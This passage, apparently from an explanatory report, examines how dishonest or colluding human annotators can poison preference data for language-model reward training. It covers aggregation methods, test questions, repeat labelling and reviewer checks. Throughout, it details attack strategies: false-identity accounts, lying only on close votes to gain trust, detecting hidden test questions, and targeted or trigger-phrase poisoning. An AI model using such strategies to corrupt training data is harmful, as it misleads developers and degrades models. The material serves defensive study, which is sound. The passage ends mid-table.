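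Some researchers have nevertheless improved models by estimating annotators' reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, who could prefer either answer or call a tie. Annotators' reliability scores averaged 0.646, where guessing evenly among the three options would score 0.33. A few people scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A vendor that dismissed its lowest scorers would therefore risk removing newcomers instead of saboteurs.

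Huang and colleagues then discarded comparisons that their model classified as ties and gave more weight to those on which reliable annotators agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting data with direct preference optimization, its win rate against a reference model on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on the same test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved on another test.

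It is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying unreliable people, because the method also removed many ambiguous examples. It classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels in the same position as one person's. The method still helped in most tests. They found systematic differences between the positions, but the labels in one position may have come from many people. They used the disagreements already in the data and did not test deliberate attacks.

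Another approach judges labels by their effect on the trained model, so it doesn't require annotators to share items. An *influence function* estimates how the reward model's errors on a set of trusted labels would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. For a comparison *z*, the estimate is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

Here ∇ℓ(*z*) describes how the comparison's loss changes with the model's parameters, ∇*L*<sub>trusted</sub> does the same for the loss on the trusted labels, and *H* measures how strongly changing the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A positive result means the comparison makes the model worse on the trusted labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that this method can detect complex biases in preference data and help non-experts label more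 like experts.

A developer could add up the influence of each annotator's labels to find people who consistently push the model in a harmful direction. This would catch some selective saboteurs whose overall agreement looks normal, if the trusted labels cover the subject they attack. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the trusted comparisons would not contain the phrase, so the false labels would barely affect the model's errors on them.

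## Colluding groups and false identities

Latent-truth models assume that annotators make mistakes independently. A colluding group deliberately breaks this assumption by coordinating its answers. One person can do the same by running several accounts that appear unrelated, called false identities or Sybils. An organiser of colluders has to recruit them, and any of them might reveal the scheme. Someone with several accounts needs no accomplices and can get around a cap on each account's share of contributions, but has to set up a separate way of getting paid for each account. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) argue in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that this requirement makes false identities harder to create on paid platforms than on social networks.

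Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two answers. All three are wrong on 0.8% of items (0.2³) if they work independently, but on 20% if one person runs all three accounts and submits the same answers from each. A latent-truth model that treats the accounts as independent multiplies the odds that their shared answer is right by four for each vote, which gives 64 to 1 when the real odds are 4 to 1.

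Coordination does damage even when the group has no particular aim. If five honest annotators who are 80% accurate are joined by five who guess separately, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, counting ties as half. If the five guessers all submit the same guess, the vote is right only 58% of the time, because their errors no longer cancel out. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated both kinds of guesser on real datasets, adding them until they supplied half of all labels. Its weighted vote improved on a simple majority in both cases, and by more against the colluders.

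A group can control the majority vote on an item by supplying most of its labels, which can take far fewer people than a majority of the workforce. Suppose honest annotators are always right and each item has at most *r* honest labels. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if more than *r* colluders label every item wrongly, majority voting returns the wrong answer to every item, and so does expectation-maximization when it starts from the majority vote. With five honest labels per item, six colluders are enough, whether there are 50 honest annotators or 5,000.

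Those six would have to label the whole dataset, which a contribution cap would prevent. Random assignment also helps. If colluders make up 10% of the workforce and a vendor assigns three people to each item at random, the group will have a majority on 2.8% of items. With five people per item, this falls to 0.9%. If annotators can choose their own tasks, the colluders can all label the items they want to influence.

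### Lying only where the vote is close

A group that always lies gives itself away, because a latent-truth model soon gives its members low or negative weights. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied a group that avoids this by answering honestly when the result is safe and lying when the vote is close. The honest answers cost the attacker nothing, since those items would not have changed anyway, and they increase the weight of the lies. The researchers looked for the set of answers that maximised

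$$\text{number of labels changed} + \lambda \sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k),$$

where α<sub>k</sub> and β<sub>k</sub> are account *k*'s accuracies on the two kinds of item, as estimated by Dawid and Skene's model, and λ sets how much the attacker values looking reliable.

The researchers added malicious accounts to three real datasets. In one, 64 annotators had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of the annotators were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the model's answers, while malicious annotators who guessed or always lied changed very few. Two malicious accounts with 250 labels each, fewer than the average honest annotator supplied, changed more than 10%. On a dataset of tweets with 20 labels per tweet, however, the attack changed at most about 2% of answers, probably because few votes were close enough for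 the group to overturn.

In another test, 5% of annotators were malicious. The model gave them high reliability scores, while accounts that guessed scored about 0.5 and those that always lied scored far lower.

Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. An ordinary annotator would know neither, though somebody inside a vendor might. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of items, the attack changed fewer answers than with full knowledge but still beat guessing and always lying. The researchers counted every changed answer as a success, including any change that corrected a mistake.

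A vendor that checks annotators' answers against known ones would not easily detect even a simple version of this strategy. If someone who is normally 84% accurate gives a wrong answer to a chosen 5% of items, their expected accuracy falls to 0.95 × 84%, or about 80%. Over 200 items, the standard error of an honest annotator's score (its typical variation by chance) is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. If a vendor with 1,000 annotators, ten of them saboteurs, investigated everyone who scored more than two standard errors below 84%, it would on average investigate about four saboteurs and 23 honest people. The results would be worse in practice, because honest annotators differ in skill and many would normally score 80%.

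### How well aggregation methods resist

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight ways of combining labels when malicious annotators made up 10% to 60% of all annotators. The tests used the same set of 1,000 tweets and a set of 8,315 product comparisons, each with only three labels.

When the malicious annotators knew nothing about other people's answers and always lied, Dawid and Skene's model was one of the two most resilient methods. Like the other methods that explicitly estimated reliability, it held up well until 40% to 50% of annotators were malicious, and then collapsed. At that point, the liars' agreement with one another seemed as strong a sign of reliability as the honest annotators' agreement.

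The ranking changed when the attackers lied only about chosen targets, which were 20% of the product comparisons or 10% of the tweets. Overall accuracy generally rose as more attackers joined, because they labelled everything else correctly, but accuracy on the targets fell. Dawid and Skene's model and a related model were the most vulnerable, because the attackers' correct labels raised their estimated reliability. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have thought the new annotators were improving the data.

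A neural network called LAA-S, which infers each item's label without giving annotators explicit reliability scores, was much more resistant to targeted lying. So was a vote that penalised annotators for taking part in disagreements. But a much smaller group of attackers who knew the aggregation method and everyone's answers could reduce the accuracy of any of the eight methods, including these two, to zero, although LAA-S did slightly better than the others. Collecting more labels per item generally made attacks harder, while the number of items each annotator labelled made little difference.

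Numerical ratings are similarly vulnerable. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two methods that combine ratings by giving more weight to people who usually rate close to the consensus. In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotional content of 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers targeted 60 texts and added four false accounts, which made up 10% of the workforce and gave each target one false rating.

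The average squared change in the targets' combined ratings was 93.69, equivalent to a shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. The false ratings stayed within the range of the honest ones, so a check for extreme values would have missed them. In a test with 20% malicious accounts, those accounts received more weight than the honest ones. These results assume an attacker who knew the method and every honest rating. Attackers who saw only some of the targets' ratings caused smaller shifts, but usually still did better than accounts that rated at random or always gave the maximum.

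Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts the ratings of each item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Suppose six equally weighted ratings are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 95. Their average is 27.5, but groups of two have averages of 11, 15 and 56.5, so the median is 15. This method can be used without knowing whether there is an attack, but it weakens as malicious ratings spread into more groups. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious accounts, the attack still shifted the results by about 3.8 degrees. The method also helps little with preference comparisons, because with only two possible answers a median is much the same as a majority vote.

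The other defence removes the accounts that most affect the results. It reduced the damage further, but the developer had to know that an attack was under way, what the attacker wanted and how many accounts were malicious. A real developer would rarely know any of these things.

### Looking for accounts that answer alike

The simplest way to run several accounts is to submit the same answers from all of them, but this is also the easiest to catch. Two independent annotators who are each 84% accurate will agree on 73% of two-option items. A workforce of 1,000 has almost 500,000 pairs, so about 950 honest pairs would agree on all of their first 20 shared items by chance. After 50 shared items, the expected number is below one. If a developer has assigned accounts enough of the same work, it can therefore group those that almost always agree and count each group as a single voter.

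Colluding annotators can avoid standing out for high agreement by varying their answers on items the attack does not target. Suppose two colluders are normally 84% accurate, judge most items independently, and give the same wrong answer to a chosen 5%. They will agree on 74.5% of items, compared with 73.1% for an honest pair. That difference would be too small to detect over 200 shared items.

The colluders' shared mistakes are much easier to see. Two honest annotators would both be wrong on about 5 of the 200 items, while the colluders would both be wrong on about 15. But a developer can count shared mistakes only if it knows the right answers, and honest annotators also share mistakes on difficult items.

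### Guarantees against arbitrary adversaries

Some researchers have instead tried to prove limits on what any group can do, whatever its strategy. Jagabathula and colleagues begin with penalties for disagreement. On each disputed item, the annotators who chose A share one penalty point equally and those who chose B share another. If five people chose A and two chose B, each of the five receives a fifth of a point and each of the two receives half a point. Annotators with high average penalties are suspects. This is the penalised vote that resisted targeted lying in Tahmasebian and colleagues' tests, but it fails when the colluders are a majority on each item, because they then receive smaller penalties than the honest annotators.

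To prevent this, the researchers designed a stricter version that, for each item, assigns each side's whole penalty to one person on that side. It chooses these people to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each person's penalties without dividing by the number of items they labelled. Suppose 1,000 honest annotators supply five labels for each of 6,000 items, and six colluders label every item wrongly. Each side receives 6,000 penalties, which comes to about six per honest annotator and 1,000 per colluder. For each item, the algorithm then accepts the answer given by whichever of the two chosen people has fewer penalties, so it picks the honest answer even though the colluders won every vote six to five.

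The guarantee is a limit on the number of items that *k* adversaries can corrupt. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be the honest annotators' penalty totals when the algorithm runs on their labels alone, from largest to smallest. If every item has at least one correct honest label, and a fraction ε of the |*H*| honest annotators make mistakes while the rest are always right, the adversaries can corrupt no more than

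$$\sum_{i=1}^{2k+\varepsilon |H|} d_i$$

items. In the example, if the honest annotators never make mistakes and the penalties spread evenly, this is 12 × 6, or 72 items out of 6,000. If 5% of the honest annotators are fallible, the limit rises to at least 372. If all of them are fallible, as people who compare language model answers surely are, the sum covers the whole dataset and the guarantee is empty.

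The penalties may still be useful in practice. Across five real datasets and six aggregation methods, removing up to ten suspected annotators improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. Nobody had planted adversaries in those datasets, so the result is evidence that the penalties find unhelpful annotators, but it does not show that they stop a planned attack.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that no aggregation method can protect every item if it treats all accounts alike and has no outside information. Each false account can mirror an honest annotator by giving the opposite answers, leaving no way to tell which of the two is honest. In the worst case, *k* adversaries can make any such method wrong on at least half of the largest set of items whose honest labels all came from *k* or fewer annotators, even when every honest annotator is perfect. This matters most for small, separate teams.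 Five adversaries could corrupt half of a project if the same five honest people label everything, but they could mirror the honest labels on very few items if thousands of people share the work at random.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow honest annotators to make mistakes but require more than half of the workforce to be honest. If annotators *j* and *k* have error rates *e<sub>j</sub>* and *e<sub>k</sub>*, they agree with probability

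$$1 - e_j - e_k + 2e_j e_k + 2c_{jk},$$

where *c<sub>jk</sub>*, the covariance, is zero for independent annotators and positive if the two tend to make mistakes on the same items. The colluders who shared lies on 5% of items agree with an honest colleague on about 70% of items, which suggests that each is 80% accurate. Two independent annotators with that accuracy would agree with each other on only 68%, but these two agree on 74.5%. The excess is a sign of collusion that a developer can measure without knowing any right answers.

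For two-option items, Kleindessner and Awasthi's method needs at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* annotators to have a constant error rate below one half and to make errors independently of everyone else. In a workforce of 100, that means 52 people, and the other 48 can do anything, including collude perfectly. If the measured agreement rates are all within β of their true values, and β is small enough, the method estimates every annotator's error rate to within *C*β<sup>1/4</sup>, where *C* depends on how close the honest error rates may come to one half. Exactly half is not enough, because two different sets of independent annotators could then produce the same agreement rates.

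Because of the fourth root, halving the possible error in an annotator's estimated accuracy requires measuring agreement 16 times more precisely, which takes about 256 times as many shared items. The requirement of a constant error rate is also unrealistic for preference comparisons, because some pairs of answers are hard for everyone and honest annotators tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that annotators' inconsistencies tended in the same direction. On such data, the method could mistake shared difficulty for collusion.

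*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) presents a method for recovering a table of numbers when some entries are missing and adversaries may have changed others by any amount. When annotators are independent, their agreement rates form a table in which each entry depends only on the product of two annotators' reliabilities. The method repeatedly fits this pattern and filters out extreme values. Its guarantee depends on which entries are available and which are corrupted, so the choice of which annotators are given the same items affects security as well as cost.

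### What a few trusted labels add

All of these methods can fail when colluders outnumber honest annotators, but a developer with some trusted labels of its own may still be able to recover. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers annotators who rate items such as translations or essays, while the developer rates a small random sample. Reliable annotators broadly agree about which items are best, so they form a large cluster. If 20% of annotators are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The developer can choose the cluster whose ratings best match its own, without assessing every annotator individually.

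The trusted ratings are necessary whenever fewer than half of the annotators are reliable. An adversary could create a group that matches the reliable one in its level of agreement and its proportion of high ratings, but gives the high ratings to different items. No one could then tell from the annotators' ratings alone which group was right.

In the simplest version of the theorem, *n* annotators rate *n* items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the annotators are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the developer's on average and their errors are independent. The rest may collude and may know how the reliable annotators behave. The developer assigns items at random and wants the best fraction β of them. Up to constant factors, if each annotator rates

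$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

items and the developer rates

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2},$$

then with at least 99% probability the method selects βn items whose average quality is no more than ε below that of the true best. A more general version allows some reliable annotators to be harsher than others, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order.

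Neither the annotators' work nor the developer's grows with the size of the dataset, but the annotators' work is enormous. Suppose 20% of annotators are reliable and the developer wants to select the better half of the items with an average loss of at most 0.1. Ignoring the constants, the developer must rate about 900 items, which is feasible, but each annotator must rate 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings they require from each annotator is probably higher than necessary. The theorem is best read as proof that an honest majority is not essential rather than as a plan for a real project.

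The guarantee also concerns average quality, so an attack on a small part of the data can stay within the permitted loss. If a group corrupts 0.5% of items, a random sample of 900 will contain about four or five of them. A developer can use trusted labels more efficiently by using them on items where clusters of annotators disagree. Suppose two clusters disagree on a set of comparisons, one cluster is right about all of them, and the developer's own reviewers are right 75% of the time. If the reviewers independently label 21 of these comparisons, most of their labels will agree with the wrong cluster less than 1% of the time.

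In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the developer rates its sample only after the annotators have finished, so that adversaries cannot adapt to its ratings. The same precaution would suit a check of items on which annotators disagree. But that check works only if honest annotators have also labelled the attacked items, because the group's members will not disagree on an item that only they have labelled.

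## Repeat labelling, test questions and reviewers

To get honest labels on every item, a developer can pay several people to label each one and go with the majority. Suppose that honest annotators never make mistakes, that 5% of the workforce colludes to vote for the wrong answer, and that the vendor picks each item's annotators at random. With one label per item, 5% of the labels are wrong. With three, the colluders win only where they hold at least two of the votes, and the probability of that is

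$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

With five labels per item, the colluding annotators need three votes, and the share of items they decide falls to 0.1%. Repetition is less effective against a bigger group. If 20% of annotators collude, they decide 10% of items with three labels each and still decide 6% with five.

### When honest annotators make mistakes

InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. If the annotators are all equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each picks the better of two answers about 84% of the time. A majority of three honest annotators is then wrong 7% of the time. If one of the three is malicious, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 30% of the time.

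The table gives the percentage of items that end up with the wrong label when colluders always vote for the worse answer.

| Colluders in the workforce | Accuracy of honest annotators | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 100% | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| None | 84% | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5% | 84% | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| 20% | 84% | 33 | 26 | 21 |

With three labels per item, colluders who make up 5% of annotators add about four percentage points of error if honest annotators sometimes make mistakes, compared with 0.7 if they never do. The colluders don't need two members on the same item when one member and one honest mistake can outvote the correct label.

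Repeat labelling therefore does little against a lone saboteur. Suppose one of 40 equally busy annotators always chooses the worse answer. With one label per comparison, this person makes an extra 2.1% of the final labels wrong. With three, the saboteur votes on three times as many comparisons but decides a smaller fraction of them, and the extra errors fall only to 1.7%. Using three labels instead of one triples the labelling bill and reduces the saboteur's damage by less than a fifth, although it more than halves the errors that honest annotators cause. With five labels, the saboteur's extra errors fall to 1.2%.

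This simple model also assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that all comparisons are equally hard. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, provides a rough test of the model. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with the researchers. If annotators and researchers were equally accurate, the model predicts that a majority of three annotators would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. The observed figure was 77%.

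Assuming that all comparisons are equally difficult is less safe when there is an attacker, who can choose which comparisons to lie about. If 95% of honest people prefer the better answer, making one of three votes malicious raises the chance of a wrong result from 0.7% to 10%. If only 60% do, the chance rises from 35% to 64%, so a single attacker can usually produce the wrong result without an accomplice.

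Repeat labelling also protects some kinds of judgement better than others. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students comparing answers agreed 70% of the time on which was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. By the same arithmetic, if one of three votes were malicious, about 33% of the verdicts on helpfulness would be wrong, but only 15% of those on harm.

### What extra labels cost

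Each additional label costs about as much as the first. At the low end, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes paying Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison and having three people make each one. The vendor Digital Divide Data puts the price at well under a dollar to several dollars for general comparisons, and substantially more for legal or medical ones. At a dollar per label, going from one label to five on 50,000 comparisons raises the cost from $50,000 to $250,000. If each label takes a $400-an-hour lawyer 15 minutes, the cost rises from $5 million to $25 million.

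A small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a fixed budget, a developer that collects three labels per comparison can buy only a third as many comparisons. For this reason, OpenAI usually collected a single label per comparison in its work on summaries. It drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, so it could measure agreement between annotators without paying for several labels on every item.

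NVIDIA did pay for repeat labelling in a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people independently scored each pair of answers, from −3 if the first was much better to 3 if the second was. NVIDIA averaged the three scores that agreed most, but discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

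This procedure removes a lone extreme score, but it can help two colluders if honest annotators are split. Suppose three honest people give −2, −1 and 1. With only these scores, NVIDIA would discard the pair because they span three points. If two colluders each add a 2, the three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second answer. NVIDIA also dropped any pair that even one person marked as having no valid answer. A single annotator could therefore remove honest comparisons on a chosen subject, even if all the others disagreed.

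The dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which indicates much closer agreement than OpenAI's 73%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to recruiting and managing annotators strictly, and partly to removing outlying scores and contested pairs. Because of these removals, the figure overstates how much the annotators initially agreed.

### Test questions

A developer can also mix in test questions with known answers and remove annotators who miss too many. Some projects use these questions as an entrance exam. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 people ten comparisons with an obvious winner, required nine correct choices, and hired 16. Passing the exam showed that people were paying attention, but they still disagreed on many of the real comparisons, where human agreement averaged 67% and ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the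 kind of task.

Screening annotators does not guarantee that they will agree with one another more often. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of annotators without giving them its screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

Tests hidden among ordinary work are harder to prepare for, but annotators who pool records of what they have seen can identify them by counting how often each question appears, even if test and ordinary questions look identical. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) exploited this weakness in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. Test questions are expensive because an expert has to settle each answer and the developer pays annotators for work that adds nothing to the dataset, so developers write few and reuse them. In the paper's main example, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions,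 each answered by three people, and 100 test questions. Everyone answers ten test questions at the start and one more on each later page of ten questions. If annotators each complete three of these later pages, an average test question appears about 29 times, while an ordinary one appears three times.

In this example, the researchers calculated that once 50 participants had joined, the group would recognise a test question more than 99.9% of the time. They then replayed the logs of a real job in which 336 people classified political texts. The simulated annotators worked properly on questions that the system flagged as likely tests and ignored the others. On average, they stayed above the job's 70% pass mark. When the job had few test questions or few labels per item, they finished in about a fifth of the usual time. In a larger job with 230 people, they saved about half the time and lost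 four percentage points of accuracy.

These simulations assumed that every worker on the job colluded. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% did, the time saved would be negligible, because a small group takes much longer to see the same test often enough. The method is therefore more useful to a large group of workers sharing a tool to save effort than to a few saboteurs.

The researchers ran an experiment with 244 crowd workers from 46 countries to see how people would use such a tool. Participants read customer reviews of clothes and shoes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. One question in five was a test. A control group worked normally, while a second group had a tool that marked every test question. The second group spent longer on the marked questions but took about as long overall as the control group. Its average accuracy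 was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% in the control group. A third group, whose tool missed a third of the tests and marked another third with low confidence, performed no differently from the control group.

After the first three pages, participants with a tool that identified the test questions got 92% of the ordinary questions right, against 64% in the control group, even though they could have neglected those questions. Checco and colleagues suggest that this knowledge made the work less stressful. The control group may also have been unusually weak, since annotators without the tool in an earlier trial got 89.7% of the ordinary questions right, about as many as those who later had it.

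The experiment is evidence about people who want to be paid and to avoid being caught. Someone who wanted to corrupt the data could use the same knowledge to answer every test question correctly and the rest falsely.

The researchers also examined possible defences:

- Raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% made them harder to recognise, but they estimate that it would have added 54% to the cost of the job.
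- Always serving the least-used test question made no significant difference.
- Timing annotators could expose those who rush ordinary questions, but it would also flag honest people who work fast, and colluders could work on several tasks at once to disguise their pace.
- Generating a new test question every time would be close to ideal, if the developer could make the questions different enough from one another.

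A developer can get new test questions cheaply from its own data. *RMB* built a reference set from comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. If three annotators are each 84% accurate and err independently, they will all agree on 59% of comparisons and be wrong on less than 1% of those. The developer could use each of these comparisons as a test only a few times, so that it would not appear much more often than ordinary questions.

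But unanimous comparisons are mostly easy ones, and test questions need a right answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. An attacker who lies only on close comparisons will therefore pass every test question without needing to recognise which ones are tests. Someone who lies about only one subject will rarely be tested on it. If the subject comes up in 2% of comparisons, only about one test question in 50 will concern it.

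### What reviewers see and control

Votes and test questions don't work well for essays, rubrics and other long answers, so vendors have reviewers read them. Ordinary reviewers may be unable to recognise an expert's falsehood, and they also miss errors they could recognise, because they often see only a sample. Claru's job advertisement *Senior Quality Reviewer* (2026) describes someone who samples finished batches, scores them and reports their accuracy to the project lead, with the goal of keeping delivered data above 95% accuracy.

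That standard would stop most careless work but let through many attacks. If five items in a batch of 1,000 are corrupt and the reviewer reads 50, the sample has only a 23% chance of including any of them. A reviewer who read everything and found all five would still report 99.5% accuracy. Rando and Tramèr misled a reward model by poisoning the same share, 0.5%, of its training data.

Reviewers who work for the vendor also have a reason to approve work. Rejected work has to be redone and may delay the vendor's payment, while a bad item that passes costs the vendor nothing unless the client notices. Claru's advertisement is not evidence that its reviewers give in to this pressure, but a client could test them by slipping known errors into their queue.

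A corrupt reviewer has far more influence than a corrupt annotator. If 50 reviewers divide the work of 1,000 annotators equally, each accepts or rejects 2% of the data, 20 times as much as one annotator produces. Suppose a corrupt reviewer receives 1,000 honest labels, of which 600 favour concise answers and 400 favour detailed ones. If the reviewer rejects 250 of the 600 as low quality, the accepted labels favour detail by 400 to 350, though none of them is false. Relabelling the accepted items would not reveal the biased selection, so a developer needs to keep the rejected work and have someone else check a sample of it.

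Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for an annotator and a reviewer to collude. Suppose one of 50 reviewers is an accomplice. An annotator who can choose that reviewer will get every corrupted item through. With random assignment, the accomplice will see only 2% of the items, so the annotator would have to submit about 5,000 to get 100 through if honest reviewers caught all the rest. If honest reviewers caught only half of the items they saw, 51% would pass, one percentage point more than without the accomplice.

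Some projects let annotators choose at least part of their work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who improve ChatGPT by summarising what a real user wanted and then rating and criticising several possible replies. They pick a task from a dashboard and see the user's prompt after clicking on it. It is unclear whether the dashboard shows the task's subject beforehand. If it does, colluders could pick the same tasks, and the vote calculations above would not hold.

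Vendors can check reviewers with blind duplicates, in which a second reviewer judges the same work without knowing the first one's decision. Comparing the two reviewers' lists of errors also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed, much as ecologists estimate how many animals they have failed to count. If one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same subtle errors, or if they have agreed to ignore the same errors.

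The second reviewer must not know the first decision, because people influence one another. In OpenAI's work on summaries, researchers who compared summaries separately agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty, but about 95% of the time after discussing them. Discussion may well have improved their judgement, but two reviewers who have talked provide little more protection against a persuasive dishonest colleague than one reviewer would.

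A developer could also hire reviewers from another vendor, who have no stake in the first vendor's payment. Honest staff at the two vendors may still disagree. NVIDIA had Scale AI's annotators judge general, scientific and programming questions, and annotators from another vendor, Translated, judge questions in other languages. Scale's annotators declared a clear winner more often than Translated's, who tended towards slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that Translated's questions were easier. A developer would need both vendors to review the same sample before treating disagreement as a warning. Someone who works for both vendors could also end up reviewing their own work.

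Some projects accept labels without review when annotators agree. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which two people marked the personal information in each text. The project accepted marks that matched closely enough, and an expert decided the rest. For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news articles in four languages, three people answered each question, and staff stepped in only when all three disagreed or when somebody appealed against a rejection. Both rules save reviewers' time for the hardest cases, but two colluders on the same item can avoid review by agreeing. If 5% of annotators collude, random assignment puts two of them together on 0.25% of items with two annotators and 0.7% of items with three. Having a reviewer check a random sample of the agreed items would close this gap with little extra work.

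### AI models as reviewers

The largest AI developers disclose little about how they check their human data. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of training and notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Published accounts of AI reviewers therefore come mostly from smaller projects and vendors.

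An AI model is cheap enough to check every item instead of a sample. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, used a model to relabel all 5,440 records that people had verified. It then compared each of 44 annotator accounts with the model and, where possible, with other annotators. The rule, fixed in advance, was to flag an account only if it did badly on both. Too few annotators had worked on the same records, so the rule flagged nobody.

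The researchers removed two accounts anyway because they often disagreed with the model. One had a kappa of 0.03 with the model over six records and the other 0.23 over 24, while the typical kappa between people was 0.64. Someone then read all 30 records and confirmed that the annotators had misunderstood the task. One record, for example, linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's own labels. This was sensible for obvious mistakes, but a project that did this routinely would train on the model's errors wherever people had correctly disagreed with it.

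The check was good at finding obvious confusion, but it would probably miss an annotator who corrupted 2% of their work. It could also favour cheats, because an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers may agree with an AI reviewer more often than an honest person does, especially if the chatbot and the reviewer use the same model.

Uber's data-labelling business checks work while annotators are still typing. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a project's instructions into separate rules. Ordinary code checks formatting rules, such as a word limit, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 check the rest. The researchers tested the system on generated conversations, each with one deliberate violation.

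| Kind of rule | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, such as message length | 100% | 100% |
| Simple wording, such as including a greeting | 82% | 91% |
| Subjective, such as a professional tone | 88% | 40% |

Three out of five flags on subjective rules were false alarms, so the system shows its flags as suggestions that annotators can dismiss. During a month of real use, annotators accepted 82% of the flags and corrected their work. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false alarms because the annotators dismissed them. This is reasonable if annotators are honest, but a malicious one could dismiss a correct flag, or reword a falsehood until the flag disappeared. If a vendor recorded dismissed flags and had another person check a sample of them, a tool designed to catch honest mistakes would also give some protection against malicious annotators.

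People who review alongside AI can also become too ready to accept its suggestions. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, shows reviewers a model's suggested label but makes them select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Because they still see the suggestion first, their agreement with the model is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the same label without seeing it.

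On the OpenAI projects that Cox investigated, the guidance forbids human reviewers to use AI to review work or write feedback, and also rules out Grammarly and machine translation. When contractors are unsure whether a chatbot wrote a piece of work, many post an example in Slack and ask their colleagues. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

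## Expert-written errors that reviewers cannot check

An error is *unverifiable* in practice if the available reviewers cannot detect it at a cost the developer will pay. For example, a colleague can give a quick opinion on whether a chatbot wrote a legal memo, but checking whether the memo misstates the law could take another lawyer several hours. Someone could usually find the error with enough time, so whether it is unverifiable depends on the budget as well as the difficulty of the subject.

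Suppose a fraction *q* of items contains an error, each undetected error costs the developer *L*, and a check that costs *c* finds an error with probability *d*. Checking every item pays for itself only if

$$q\,d\,L > c.$$

If 1% of memos contain an error, each error does $10,000 of damage, and a second lawyer finds half of them, a check is worth $50 per memo. An hour of a lawyer's time at $400 costs eight times as much. But a malicious annotator would choose errors that do more damage than ordinary mistakes, so a developer that bases its checking budget on ordinary mistakes will check too little.

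Some errors remain in a dataset only because nobody checked for them. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) points to a conversation in Anthropic's published data that contains instructions for a petrol bomb but has the lowest harm rating. Any reviewer could have corrected that rating in seconds, but the errors in the table are harder to correct.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reviewer would have to do |
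|---|---|---|
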